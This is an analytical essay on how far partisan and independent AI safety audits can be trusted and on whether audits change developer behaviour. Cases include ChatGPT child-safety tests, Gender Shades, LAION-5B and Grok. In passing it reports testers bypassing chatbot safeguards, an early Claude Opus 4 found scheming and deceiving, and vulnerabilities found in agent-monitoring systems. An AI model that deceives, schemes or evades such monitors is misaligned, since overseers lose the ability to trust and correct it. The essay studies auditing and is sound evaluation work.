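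The GPT-5 report has the same weakness. The group sent 120 prompts to each of two OpenAI models. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, concluded that without oversight AI companies "will continue to trade safety for engagement no matter the cost", as Quinn reported for the technology news site DIGIT. But 240 replies from one company's models are weak evidence for a claim about AI companies in general, though the claim may be true. The group's counts are more trustworthy than its commentary.

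### *Safety Not Found*

The group again tested ChatGPT with simulated child users for *Safety Not Found*, a report published in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) credits the report to the "Center for Countering Digital Harm". The name is a mistake, since the article also credits that organization with the *Fake Friend* research.

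The researchers tested whether ChatGPT kept OpenAI's promises about alerts to parents, safeguards on suicide and self-harm, and "age-appropriate" behavior meant to reduce emotional dependence. They judged 41% of its replies harmful, and 82% when they used simple techniques to get around the safeguards. ChatGPT wrote a "final goodbye" letter for a simulated 13-year-old, and in almost all cases it failed to alert parents.

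Newsroom America's article doesn't give the number of replies, the wording of the scenarios or the scoring rule, and it includes no response from OpenAI. Without the number of replies, readers can't calculate even the margin of error.

The 41% is evidence that a child who asks ChatGPT about these subjects, without any tricks, may get a dangerous answer, but it doesn't measure how often children ask. The 2025 figure was 53%, but it came from an older model that the researchers reached through the API. To show whether ChatGPT had become safer, both tests would need the same prompts, scoring rule and kind of access. The article doesn't mention the drop from 53% to 41%, which would be good news if the two tests were comparable.

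The 82% measures how well the safeguards stand up to someone who wants a harmful answer. This is fair to test, because a teenager who gets a refusal may well try again, but it would be wrong to present 82% as what ordinary users experience. The number could also mean two things. If the testers tried the workarounds on every prompt, the workarounds led to harmful replies 82% of the time. If they tried them only where ChatGPT had first given a safe reply, and added the new failures to the earlier ones, the workarounds succeeded on 41 of every 59 prompts they were tried on, or about 69%. At least the group reported the two rates separately, and Newsroom America put the lower one in its headline.

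The missing alerts have to be compared with what OpenAI promised. OpenAI wrote in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that parents "may be notified" in rare cases, when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. The Youth AI Safety Institute quotes similar wording for the parental controls behind the teen mode, which offer notifications "in limited high-risk situations". A request for a goodbye letter surely qualifies, but many milder conversations would not. "Almost all cases" therefore means little until readers know how many of the conversations should have triggered an alert.

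News coverage of the institute's October test had a similar problem. A conversation contains many prompts and might need only one alert, but the headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes it look as if the system failed 448 times.

According to Newsroom America, the group also said the stakes are too high for safeguards "to fail even once". No chatbot could meet that standard, so a group that holds it can call any result a failure. The group also has a reason to want bad results, since it says its earlier research is helping the $2 billion case that the Oregon Department of Justice announced in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026).

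### The biases of other evaluators

Academics want novel results. A study that finds a chatbot treats everyone alike is harder to publish than one that finds discrimination, so some reassuring results probably go unpublished. Academic tests can follow a political agenda too. For the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), Canadian researchers took seven categories of harm from a bill, C-34, and tested six of them in English and French, leaving out child sexual abuse material for legal reasons. Following the bill makes the audit useful to legislators, but it also means politicians helped choose the questions.

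Commercial auditors want repeat business, which affects measurement more directly than a campaigning group's commitment to its cause does. Pollution auditors in Gujarat missed most of the factories that broke the limit for particulates. No one has shown a comparable error in a campaigning group's scoring of a chatbot, but no one has run the equivalent experiment on such groups either.

Governments' political aims influence what they test and which results they publish. The British institute gave up testing for bias, and the Trump administration stopped its own center from publishing assessments. Even a flawless test can mislead the public if officials publish only the convenient results.

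### Whether open partisanship is easier to correct for

Campaigners can reply that their aims are public, whereas few readers know who an auditor's other clients are. This argument has some merit, and a simple calculation shows how much.

Suppose a reader thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. A neutral tester would call it dangerous 90% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't. After a bad report from that tester, the probability that the chatbot is dangerous is

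0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 90%

A campaigning group would call it dangerous 95% of the time if it is, but also 60% of the time if it isn't. After a bad report from the group, the probability is only

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%

A reader who knows about the campaign can limit their confidence to 61%, while one who mistakes the group for a neutral tester will be 90% sure. Hidden ties cause this mistake, so a group that is open about its partisanship does less damage than an equally biased group that hides it.

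Nobody knows the real numbers. Readers can see which way a campaigner leans but not how far, so an opponent of regulation may dismiss the report entirely while a supporter accepts all of it. Readers also need to know who ran the test to make the correction, and anyone who looked up the "Center for Countering Digital Harm" might not have found the petition. A group with an open cause can also have hidden ties, for instance to a donor with shares in a competitor.

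By the same numbers, a campaigner's praise is unusually convincing. The group in the example would call a safe chatbot safe 40% of the time and a dangerous one safe only 5% of the time. After a favorable report, the probability that the chatbot is safe is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%, almost as high as if the neutral tester had written the report.

In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate worked with CNN to test ten chatbots by posing as 13-year-old boys planning shootings, assassinations and bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten were willing to help, while Anthropic's Claude "reliably discouraged" the would-be attackers. This praise for Claude counts against the claim that the group stays silent when a product does well, but it also served the group's campaign by showing that the other companies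 could do better.

A group gives better evidence of fairness when it judges a product mildly despite standing to gain from condemning it. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate published *Fake Friend*, PBS reported that Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT only a "moderate risk" for teenagers. Both groups campaign for children's safety online and could have used a worse rating, but that shared motive evidently didn't determine the result.

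### What would let a skeptic trust a partisan test

A skeptic has less need to guess at a group's bias if the group lets outsiders check its work.

Before testing, the group should write down its prompts, the number of repeats, the scoring rule and the figure it will lead with. If it worries that the developer will prepare for the test, it can publish only a hash of this plan, a short code computed from the file. When the group later releases the file, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that nothing has changed. For *Fake Friend*, the researchers wrote 20 prompts for each character beforehand and improvised some follow-ups during the conversations. They calculated the 53% from the 60 prepared prompts alone, so the improvisation affected only the examples. In August 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute published questions about ChatGPT for Teens before testing it, including how long alerts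 take to arrive. It also called some of OpenAI's plans "the right commitments", which a group that had already made up its mind might not have done.

Publishing prompts and replies lets critics rescore the replies. *Fake Friend* lists its prompts in an appendix, and Ahmed told Education Week that full transcripts were in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's reports or available from its research team. Some replies are too dangerous to print, and the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* blacks out a diet plan. A group could show such passages to researchers privately. A developer might also fix only its model's replies to the published prompts, so a group that plans to test again should withhold a random half of its prompts.

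Testing rival products shows whether a failure rate is unusual. The Canadian audit, which included 420 multi-step attacks, found that the share of harmful replies ranged from under 2% on the most resistant system to roughly two-thirds on the most permissive. With such a wide range, a parent can't judge from ChatGPT's 41% alone whether another chatbot would be safer. She also can't compare the 41% with the Canadian figures, because the prompts and scoring were different. The test with CNN allowed a direct comparison. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the test covered more than 700 replies, and that Perplexity and Meta AI gave help in virtually every interaction.

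A right of reply means sending the developer the findings before publication, with time to check them, and publishing its answer. This is fair to the developer and can also improve the test. OpenAI disclosed the three-hour wait for parental alerts only after the Youth AI Safety Institute had shown it a draft. After the CNN test, OpenAI and Google pointed to newer models. That was reasonable, since testing had ended in December and the results came out in March, but it didn't make the results wrong. A company can also waste the opportunity. The Independent's *Teenagers are turning to ChatGPT for advice* reports that OpenAI responded to *Fake Friend* by describing its continuing work on sensitive conversations, without directly addressing the findings. The group later reported 20 harmful replies through OpenAI's own reporting channel and received an answer about one of them.

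Outside scoring would address the weakest part of *Fake Friend*, which is that the group's own staff scored the replies. Clinicians with no role in the campaign could score a random sample of 200 replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The group would then publish the failure rate the clinicians found beside its own. If the staff found 53% and the clinicians 50%, the charge of biased scoring would be much weaker.

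Corrections take longer to judge. A group should date them, put them where readers of the original will see them, and say whether the main figure changed. A correction in the product's favor is especially good evidence of fairness because it weakens the campaign's case.

| Practice | Bias it limits | *Fake Friend* (2025) | *Safety Not Found* (2026), according to Newsroom America |
|---|---|---|---|
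| Method fixed in advance | Measuring, reporting | Prompts written beforehand | Not stated |
| Prompts and replies published | Measuring, reporting | Prompts in an appendix; transcripts in the report or on request | A few replies described |
| Rival products tested | Reporting | ChatGPT only | ChatGPT only |
| Right of reply | Measuring, reporting | OpenAI commented to the press | No reply from OpenAI |
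| Outside scoring | Measuring | Own researchers; the Associated Press reviewed over three hours of chats | Not stated |
| Published corrections | Reporting | None stated | None stated |

A skeptic who has read only the news article has more reason to believe some findings of *Safety Not Found* than others. The missing alerts are fairly believable, because Common Sense Media had found the same problem a month earlier with its own accounts. But OpenAI's objection about newly linked accounts may apply to both tests.

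The 41% figure is harder to accept because tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute and Transluce found that recent models rarely helped with suicide. *Safety Not Found* may have used harder prompts, covered more kinds of harm or counted milder replies as harmful. The prompts and the scoring rule would show which of these explains the difference, and an outsider with an ordinary account could then try the same prompts.

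## When an outside audit changes what a developer does

An audit influences a developer if it causes a change that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the audit, so claims of influence are hard to check. Because companies update their products all the time, a change that follows an audit may not have resulted from it. A fault that an advocacy group can find with ordinary accounts has often upset customers and reporters too, and when the company fixes it, each of them may claim credit.

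Influence is also a poor measure of an audit's quality, because a company can ignore a sound audit or act on a flawed one in response to bad press.

### Five tests of influence

Five kinds of evidence help separate an audit's effect from everything else going on at the time:

- Timing: did the change come after the developer learned of the finding, and soon enough for the finding to be a plausible reason?
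- The company's own explanation: does it credit the audit or something else?
- Match: does the change fix the particular fault that the auditors found?
- Comparison: did similar products that nobody had audited improve just as much?
- Retest: does the fault stay fixed when someone looks again, preferably with new prompts?

The timing of a fix is better evidence that an audit didn't influence a developer than that it did. The relevant date is when the developer heard about the finding, which may be weeks before publication. If a fix that needs months of engineering appears within days of that date, the company had probably started work before the audit.

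A company's explanation for a change can understate or overstate an audit's influence. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason not to admit that outsiders found a fault, while one that wants to look responsible may credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned. A match between the finding and the fix is harder to fake, provided the finding was specific, but a general promise to "strengthen safeguards" would match almost any audit of a chatbot.

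Comparison comes closest to an experiment. Suppose an audited product's failure rate falls from 30% to 10%, while a similar unaudited product's rate falls from 30% to 20%. The audit's estimated effect is then

(30 − 10) − (30 − 20) = 10 percentage points

because the other ten points would probably have come anyway. This estimate can be too low, since competitors also read published audits and may quietly fix their own products.

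A retest can't show who caused a change, but it can show whether there was much of a change to explain.

### Publicity: Gender Shades

Few later cases have evidence as good as that from the 2018 Gender Shades audit. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

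In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the test again and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
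| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The three audited companies' average error on darker-skinned women fell from 30.0% to 7.5%. Kairos and Amazon, which nobody had given the same test before, averaged 26.9% in August, close to where the audited companies had started. If we guess that those two also began at about 30%, the audit's estimated effect is (30.0 − 7.5) − (30.0 − 26.9), or about 19 points. Even without a known starting figure, the comparison makes it hard to believe that the whole industry was fixing the problem by itself.

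The other evidence is mostly consistent with this. Microsoft announced its update in June 2018 and said it had expanded its training data to cover more skin tones, which was what it needed to do to address the finding. IBM's case is less clear. In February, the month the study came out, IBM said it had been steadily improving its software and was about to release a new version. The researchers had sent the companies their results before publication, but a new version that soon suggests that some of the work was already under way. The audit may have sped up or redirected IBM's update rather than caused it.

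IBM's case also shows why a retest matters. The company said its new version was nearly ten times as accurate on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini tested it and found that the error rate had only halved. IBM may have reported its results honestly, since it had used its own photographs and settings, but anyone relying on its announcement would have thought the problem was almost gone.

The retest used the same photographs as the first audit and checked the same task. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues warn that companies may improve on the task an audit publicized and neglect related ones, such as estimating age. An auditor who wants a broader fix has to test more than one task, or keep some tests secret.

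Publicity had less effect on Amazon. When *Actionable Auditing* came out in January 2019, Amazon objected that the researchers had tested an older version of its software, and that guessing gender is different from matching a face to an identity, which is what police use the software for. The second point is correct, but it doesn't explain why the software guessed gender so badly. In June 2020, Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to American police for a year. It announced this 17 months after the findings and about two weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd, during protests across American cities. IBM and Microsoft made similar announcements the same week. The protests explain the timing much better than the audits do, though people sometimes credit the audits. The audits had given critics of the technology something to cite.

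### Pressure through a supplier: the AI teddy bear

A little-known company may have little reputation to protect but depend on a larger company that has more to lose. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that has published reports on dangerous toys for decades, tested several toys with built-in chatbots. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The group reported in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* that Kumma told testers where to find knives and matches and, once they had raised the subject of sex, discussed fetishes in detail. The bear's safeguards tended to weaken as conversations got longer.

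OpenAI told the group within days that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, which forbid developers from endangering or sexualizing minors. FoloToy took its products off sale, citing the concerns in the group's report.

This case easily passes the first three tests. The action was quick, the toy maker named the report, and the suspension applied to the product that had failed. There was no lawsuit or government order that could explain the suspension instead. News coverage certainly helped, but reporters were covering the group's findings, so the coverage was part of how the audit worked.

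FoloToy put Kumma back on sale before the end of November, after what it described as a full week of review and testing. The technology news site Futurism reported that the company was offering OpenAI's models again. The relaunched bear may well have been safer, since a week is long enough to rewrite a toy's standing instructions and switch to a newer model. But a week of the company's own tests is weak evidence that it fixed a fault that appeared mainly in long conversations.

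Pressure through a supplier also affects only the customer that an auditor has caught. In December 2025 the group reported that another AI toy, a rabbit made by Alilo, would also talk about sexual fetishes. The first report would have had much wider influence if OpenAI had responded by checking every toy that used its models. A toy maker that loses one supplier can turn to another, or to a free model that nobody can switch off.

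### A dataset withdrawn: LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit, published LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).

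Looking at such images is illegal for most researchers, so Thiel had to search without seeing them. LAION had already scored each image on how likely it was to be unsafe. Thiel took the links with very high scores and ran the images through software that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Thiel then looked for other entries that closely resembled the matches. The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside partners, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, helped confirm 1,008 of them.

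LAION took the dataset offline as the report came out, saying it wanted to make sure the data was safe before republishing it. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organizations, and said these included the 1,008 from Stanford. The timing, LAION's explanation and the overlap with Stanford's links are all evidence that the audit prompted these changes.

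Thiel could audit LAION's data only because LAION had published it. Companies that train image generators on private datasets don't let outsiders search them, so LAION's data can't be compared with theirs. LAION was publicly embarrassed by a problem that more secretive developers may share.

An audit can't recall copies that people have already downloaded or remove what a model has already learned. Thiel therefore recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. In August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page. This matched the recommendation but came eight months after it, and Runway called the removal a planned retirement of old research models. That may be the real reason, or Runway may have preferred not to mention abuse images. The audit clearly influenced LAION and may also have influenced Runway.

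An earlier audit had much less effect. In 2021, Abeba Birhane and two colleagues reported that a smaller LAION dataset contained pornography, including images of rape, along with racist and sexist captions. LAION released LAION-5B the following year. Possessing child abuse images is a crime almost everywhere, which probably explains why the later finding got a response overnight.

### Grok: several audits and a great deal of outrage

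In late December 2025 the social network X let users edit any picture on the platform with one click, using Elon Musk's AI tool Grok. Many used it to undress women. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, published the first large count on January 5 in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). It had collected about 20,000 images that Grok posted around New Year, and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified about 2% of all the images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. AI Forensics also reported in a policy brief that 95% of the messages addressed to Grok were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that many users were altering strangers' photographs.

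X limited the feature to paying users on January 9. On January 14 it announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8. An AI tool classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualized. Researchers also used AI, followed by a manual check, to identify 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts give an estimate of about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

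Because the sample was so large, chance could move the 3 million estimate by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children rests on 101 images, so the true number could easily lie between 19,000 and 28,000, even if every judgment about age was right. The group's definition matters more than chance, because the group counted a photorealistic picture of anyone in swimwear as sexualized. The researchers didn't see the prompts or the original photographs and say they can't tell how many people had consented, so the 3 million is an estimate of sexualized images rather than victims.

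Other counts suggest the scale is right. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* describes an analysis of 525,000 images using two AI models. The North Carolina Department of Justice quotes the newspaper's result as 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 41% were sexualized images of women, which would be about 1.8 million. The New York Times has no petition against X, so its count is a useful check on the count from a group that campaigns and that X once sued.

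#### Who made X act?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its figures on January 22, eight days after the second restriction. Unless X had seen them in advance, they can't have caused either restriction, although anyone who remembers the 3 million figure and the restrictions together could easily assume that one led to the other.

AI Forensics published its report four days before the first restriction, but nearly every other source of pressure also preceded that restriction. By then women were complaining publicly about altered pictures of themselves, and newspapers were covering the story every day. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that links the limit on non-paying users to the global backlash, which included temporary bans in Malaysia and Indonesia and investigations elsewhere. The company credits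 no audit. In a statement quoted in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), it said it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

An audit could matter even if it only hastened a decision. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made an average of 190 sexualized images a minute, which is more than 270,000 a day. Nobody can show that AI Forensics' report brought the first restriction forward, but if it did so by even one day, it may have prevented many thousands of these images.

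*Grok’d*, by the British nonprofit CIR, which investigates online abuse, points out that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana have been "far less visibly abused at scale". Those tools already had basic safeguards. The comparison is good evidence that X could have prevented much of the abuse, but not that an audit persuaded it to try.

#### A fix where people were looking

AI Forensics repeated its count, which few auditors do. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images on X showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. X announced its technical measures only on the 14th, so the paywall or some unannounced change had probably already caused much of the drop.

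The improvement was real but limited. Grok still produced far more explicit pictures on its own website and app than on X. The New York Times found that Grok now largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but would put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Its developer had fixed the widely reported request on X, where the results were public, so a group that repeated only its original test would have reported a near-complete success.

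Many state officials noticed the gap. The North Carolina Department of Justice accepted that the company's measures "appear to have reduced the number of sexualized images", but wanted the existing ones removed as well. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) announced a letter from 35 attorneys general of both parties on January 23, and cited an analysis that had counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* refers to "numerous news reports" in its background section. The officials drew on both counts and journalism, so their attention can't be credited to any single audit.

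### From an audit to a lawsuit

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's study was too late to influence the January restrictions, but it was useful ten months later, when Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws. The states filed separate suits on November 23, 2026. As Silverman reports, Oregon's complaint repeats the study's main estimates, including one sexualized image of a child about every 41 seconds. The state also said nearly 30% of the sexualized images of children in the study were still publicly accessible on X a week or more after researchers had identified them. The study had found only 101 such images, so this is about 30 posts, but each should have been easy to take down. Virginia is also using the group's research, according to the group's own statement in Newsroom America.

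Both states argue that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. A count of images helps that argument because it shows how Grok's output compared with what the companies had promised. Virginia is asking for up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). The number of images matters more when penalties are set per violation, though a court would first have to decide what qualifies as one violation.

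Oregon alleges in its complaint that Grok lacked protections that are standard in the industry, including evaluation by independent third parties. If a court agreed, developers would have a legal reason to let outsiders test their products before release, which would probably influence them more than any single finding about Grok.

Besides audits, Oregon cites the reports of suspected child exploitation that X and its AI company sent to a national clearinghouse. The number of reports rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January. Part of the rise could reflect better detection, but the numbers come from the companies themselves, so the defense will find them harder to attack than an advocacy group's sample.

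Oregon sued OpenAI for $2.035 billion six days before the Grok suits. The Oregon Department of Justice said when it announced the suit that "multiple studies" had shown ChatGPT exposing children to harmful messages about self-harm, eating disorders and suicide. The Center for Countering Digital Hate says that *Fake Friend* is helping the state, but *Safety Not Found* came out after Oregon filed.

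So far, these suits are evidence that audits influence attorneys general. Whether the suits also change Grok or ChatGPT depends on settlements or judgments that may be years away. A settlement that required regular outside tests would be the clearest sign of success, because Oregon says such testing was missing.

### Changes that lawsuits and news reports explain better

*Fake Friend* can also look more influential than it was if judged only by the timing and content of OpenAI's later changes. The study came out on August 6, 2025, and criticized ChatGPT for having no effective parental controls. OpenAI promised parental controls later that month and launched them at the end of September.

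But OpenAI made its promise on August 26, the day the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company over his suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against OpenAI. The company's post that day began with recent cases of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises and did not mention the study. A similar suit against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, had already survived that company's attempt to get most of it dismissed, so OpenAI had good reason to take the Raines' claims seriously. OpenAI may have been planning parental controls before either event. The lawsuit better explains the date, and the study at most added to the pressure.

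One change at Character.AI matched an outside recommendation even more closely. In April 2025 Common Sense Media tested several companion chatbots, including Character.AI's, and concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. In October Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. However, the company's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators, and families had been suing it since the previous year. The test may have influenced the company indirectly by contributing to those news reports, but outsiders have no way to measure how much.

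Smaller changes are sometimes easier to attribute to an audit. For example, OpenAI added a help-page note about the three-hour wait for parental alerts after seeing the Youth AI Safety Institute's draft. The draft is almost certainly the reason, since nobody was suing OpenAI over the note and parents would hardly have noticed it was missing. The institute did not get a working alert, but parents who read the note will at least know when to start relying on the feature.

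Companies also ignore many findings, as OpenAI did with 19 of the 20 harmful replies that the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported to it. Such cases get little attention, and evaluators have no reason to advertise them, so collections of famous audits make influence look more common than it is. Influence can also be underestimated, because a developer that expects outsiders to test its next product may fix faults before anyone finds them. None of the five tests could detect this effect of an expected audit.

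### Change from inside a company

Evaluators with privileged access can influence a developer before the public sees a product. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. It wanted to know the worst someone could do with them, so it trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. Before publishing the results, it asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method.

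OpenAI's model card, the document that accompanies a release, lists which of the reviewers' recommendations the company adopted and which it rejected. For example, OpenAI stated how much money and expertise it assumed an attacker would have and ran further tests of the model's hacking ability, but it declined to drop one of the biology tests it relied on. In October, METR published its own account of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, so readers can compare the two accounts.

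Few companies explain an outsider's influence in this much detail. OpenAI's list of the advice it rejected makes the credit it gives its reviewers more believable, because a company that only wanted to flatter them would have left the list out. But the review changed the evidence about the models without changing the models themselves. OpenAI still concluded that they fell below its threshold for high risk, and released them. The reviewers may have made that conclusion more reliable, which is useful but different from getting a product fixed.

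Apollo Research's test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably did more to inform the public than to change what Anthropic did. In 2025, Apollo examined an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version instead. It wrote in the system card that Apollo's findings largely matched its own. Anthropic attributed the behavior to the early version's tendency to obey harmful standing instructions, and said it had since mostly corrected this. If Anthropic had already seen the problem, it would probably have fixed it without Apollo. The public, however, learned that an outside evaluator had considered one version unfit for use.

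An evaluator with access can also report findings that lead to no visible change. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had invited the attack, so it presumably wanted to fix what METR found. The evaluator should return a few months later, try the same attacks and some new ones, and publish how many succeed. Similarly, METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report would count as influence only if the company changed its next report or its safeguards because of it.

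Inside evaluators have an advantage on two of the five tests. They know exactly when the developer heard about a problem, and they may be able to read the plans that existed beforehand, so they could establish what would have happened without them far better than an advocacy group can. But they have an interest in claiming influence, because influence justifies the arrangement, and the developer has an interest in agreeing.

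### Which audits lead to accountability

Single cases can't show how often audits work. Birhane and colleagues tried to answer that question in a 2024 review by looking for concrete consequences, such as a company redesigning or recalling a product, or a government restricting its use. They found that these were fairly uncommon, and that only a subset of audits achieved the accountability they were meant to produce.

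They connect an audit's success to the combination of its design, methods and institutional setting. They divide an audit into four stages: discovering a harm, choosing a standard, measuring performance against it, and communicating the results to people who can act on them, which may include campaigning. A study that stops after the third stage can be excellent research and still leave the product unchanged.

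In each of the successful cases, someone with the power to act received a finding specific enough to act on, which fits this scheme well. Gender Shades set a simple standard, that software should work about equally well for everyone, and the companies received its results before the public did. The toy testers' findings reached a supplier that could cut the maker off the same week. Thiel's report listed links that LAION could delete.

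This also gives advocacy groups a role that technically stronger evaluators may neglect. An advocacy group's contacts with reporters, parents and attorneys general are a reason to check its numbers carefully, but they also help its findings reach people who can change something. A university lab without those contacts might gain more influence by working with such a group than by improving its statistics.

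The review probably misses some influential academic work because it drew its academic studies from computing conferences and did not search general journals such as *Science*, where one of the most successful audits appeared. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that software used to choose patients for extra care underestimated how sick Black patients were, because it predicted the cost of their treatment rather than their illness. The manufacturer confirmed the finding on its own data from 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84% on their measure. This was an experiment and doesn't show what hospitals later used, but few advocacy groups have had such a response from a developer.

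A change that follows an audit can be credited to the audit only if it passes the five tests. The cases above pass them to very different degrees.

### The cases against the five tests

| Audit and change | Timing | Company's explanation | Match | Comparison | Retest | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades; new facial analysis software | Within months, though IBM had already begun | Microsoft and IBM responded to the concern | Close | Unaudited companies did much worse, but have no earlier figures | Large gains; IBM's smaller than it announced | Very likely |
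| US PIRG Education Fund; Kumma suspended | Days | FoloToy cited the report | Close | Another AI toy had a similar fault | Back on sale after the maker's own tests | Clear but brief |
| Stanford; LAION-5B withdrawn | Immediate | LAION credited Stanford | Exact | None available | LAION checked links against outside lists | Clear |
| Stanford; Runway removes Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Eight months | Planned retirement | Close | None available | Not applicable | Possible |
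| AI Forensics; X restricts Grok | Four days | Misuse by "bad actors" | Partial | Other tools already had safeguards | Better on X, not on Grok's site or app | Possible, among many pressures |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate; X restricts Grok | Study came afterwards | No credit | Partial | No help | As above | None on the restrictions; some on the lawsuits |
| *Fake Friend*; ChatGPT's parental controls | Weeks, but the same day as a lawsuit | Recent crises | Close | No clean comparison | Alerts failed on new accounts in 2026 | Weak |
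| Youth AI Safety Institute; OpenAI's help pages | After OpenAI saw a draft | None given | Exact | Not needed | Not applicable | Very likely, but small |
| METR and others; gpt-oss risk tests | Before release | OpenAI listed the advice it took | Exact | None available | Reviewers published a follow-up | Clear, on the evidence only |
| Apollo Research; Claude Opus 4 | Before release | Anthropic had seen the same problem | Close | None available | Anthropic's own tests | Uncertain |
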